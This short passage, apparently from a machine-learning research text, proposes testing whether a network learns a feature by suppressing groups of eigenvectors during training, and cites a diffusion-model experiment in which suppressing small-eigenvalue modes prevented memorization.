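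One can also intervene during training by suppressing a group of eigenvectors and checking whether the network still learns the feature. The closest existing example is an experiment on diffusion models by Urfin and colleagues, in which suppressing the small-eigenvalue modes prevented memorization. However, they suppressed a large group of modes, and a test for a single feature would need to leave the rest of the training almost unchanged.
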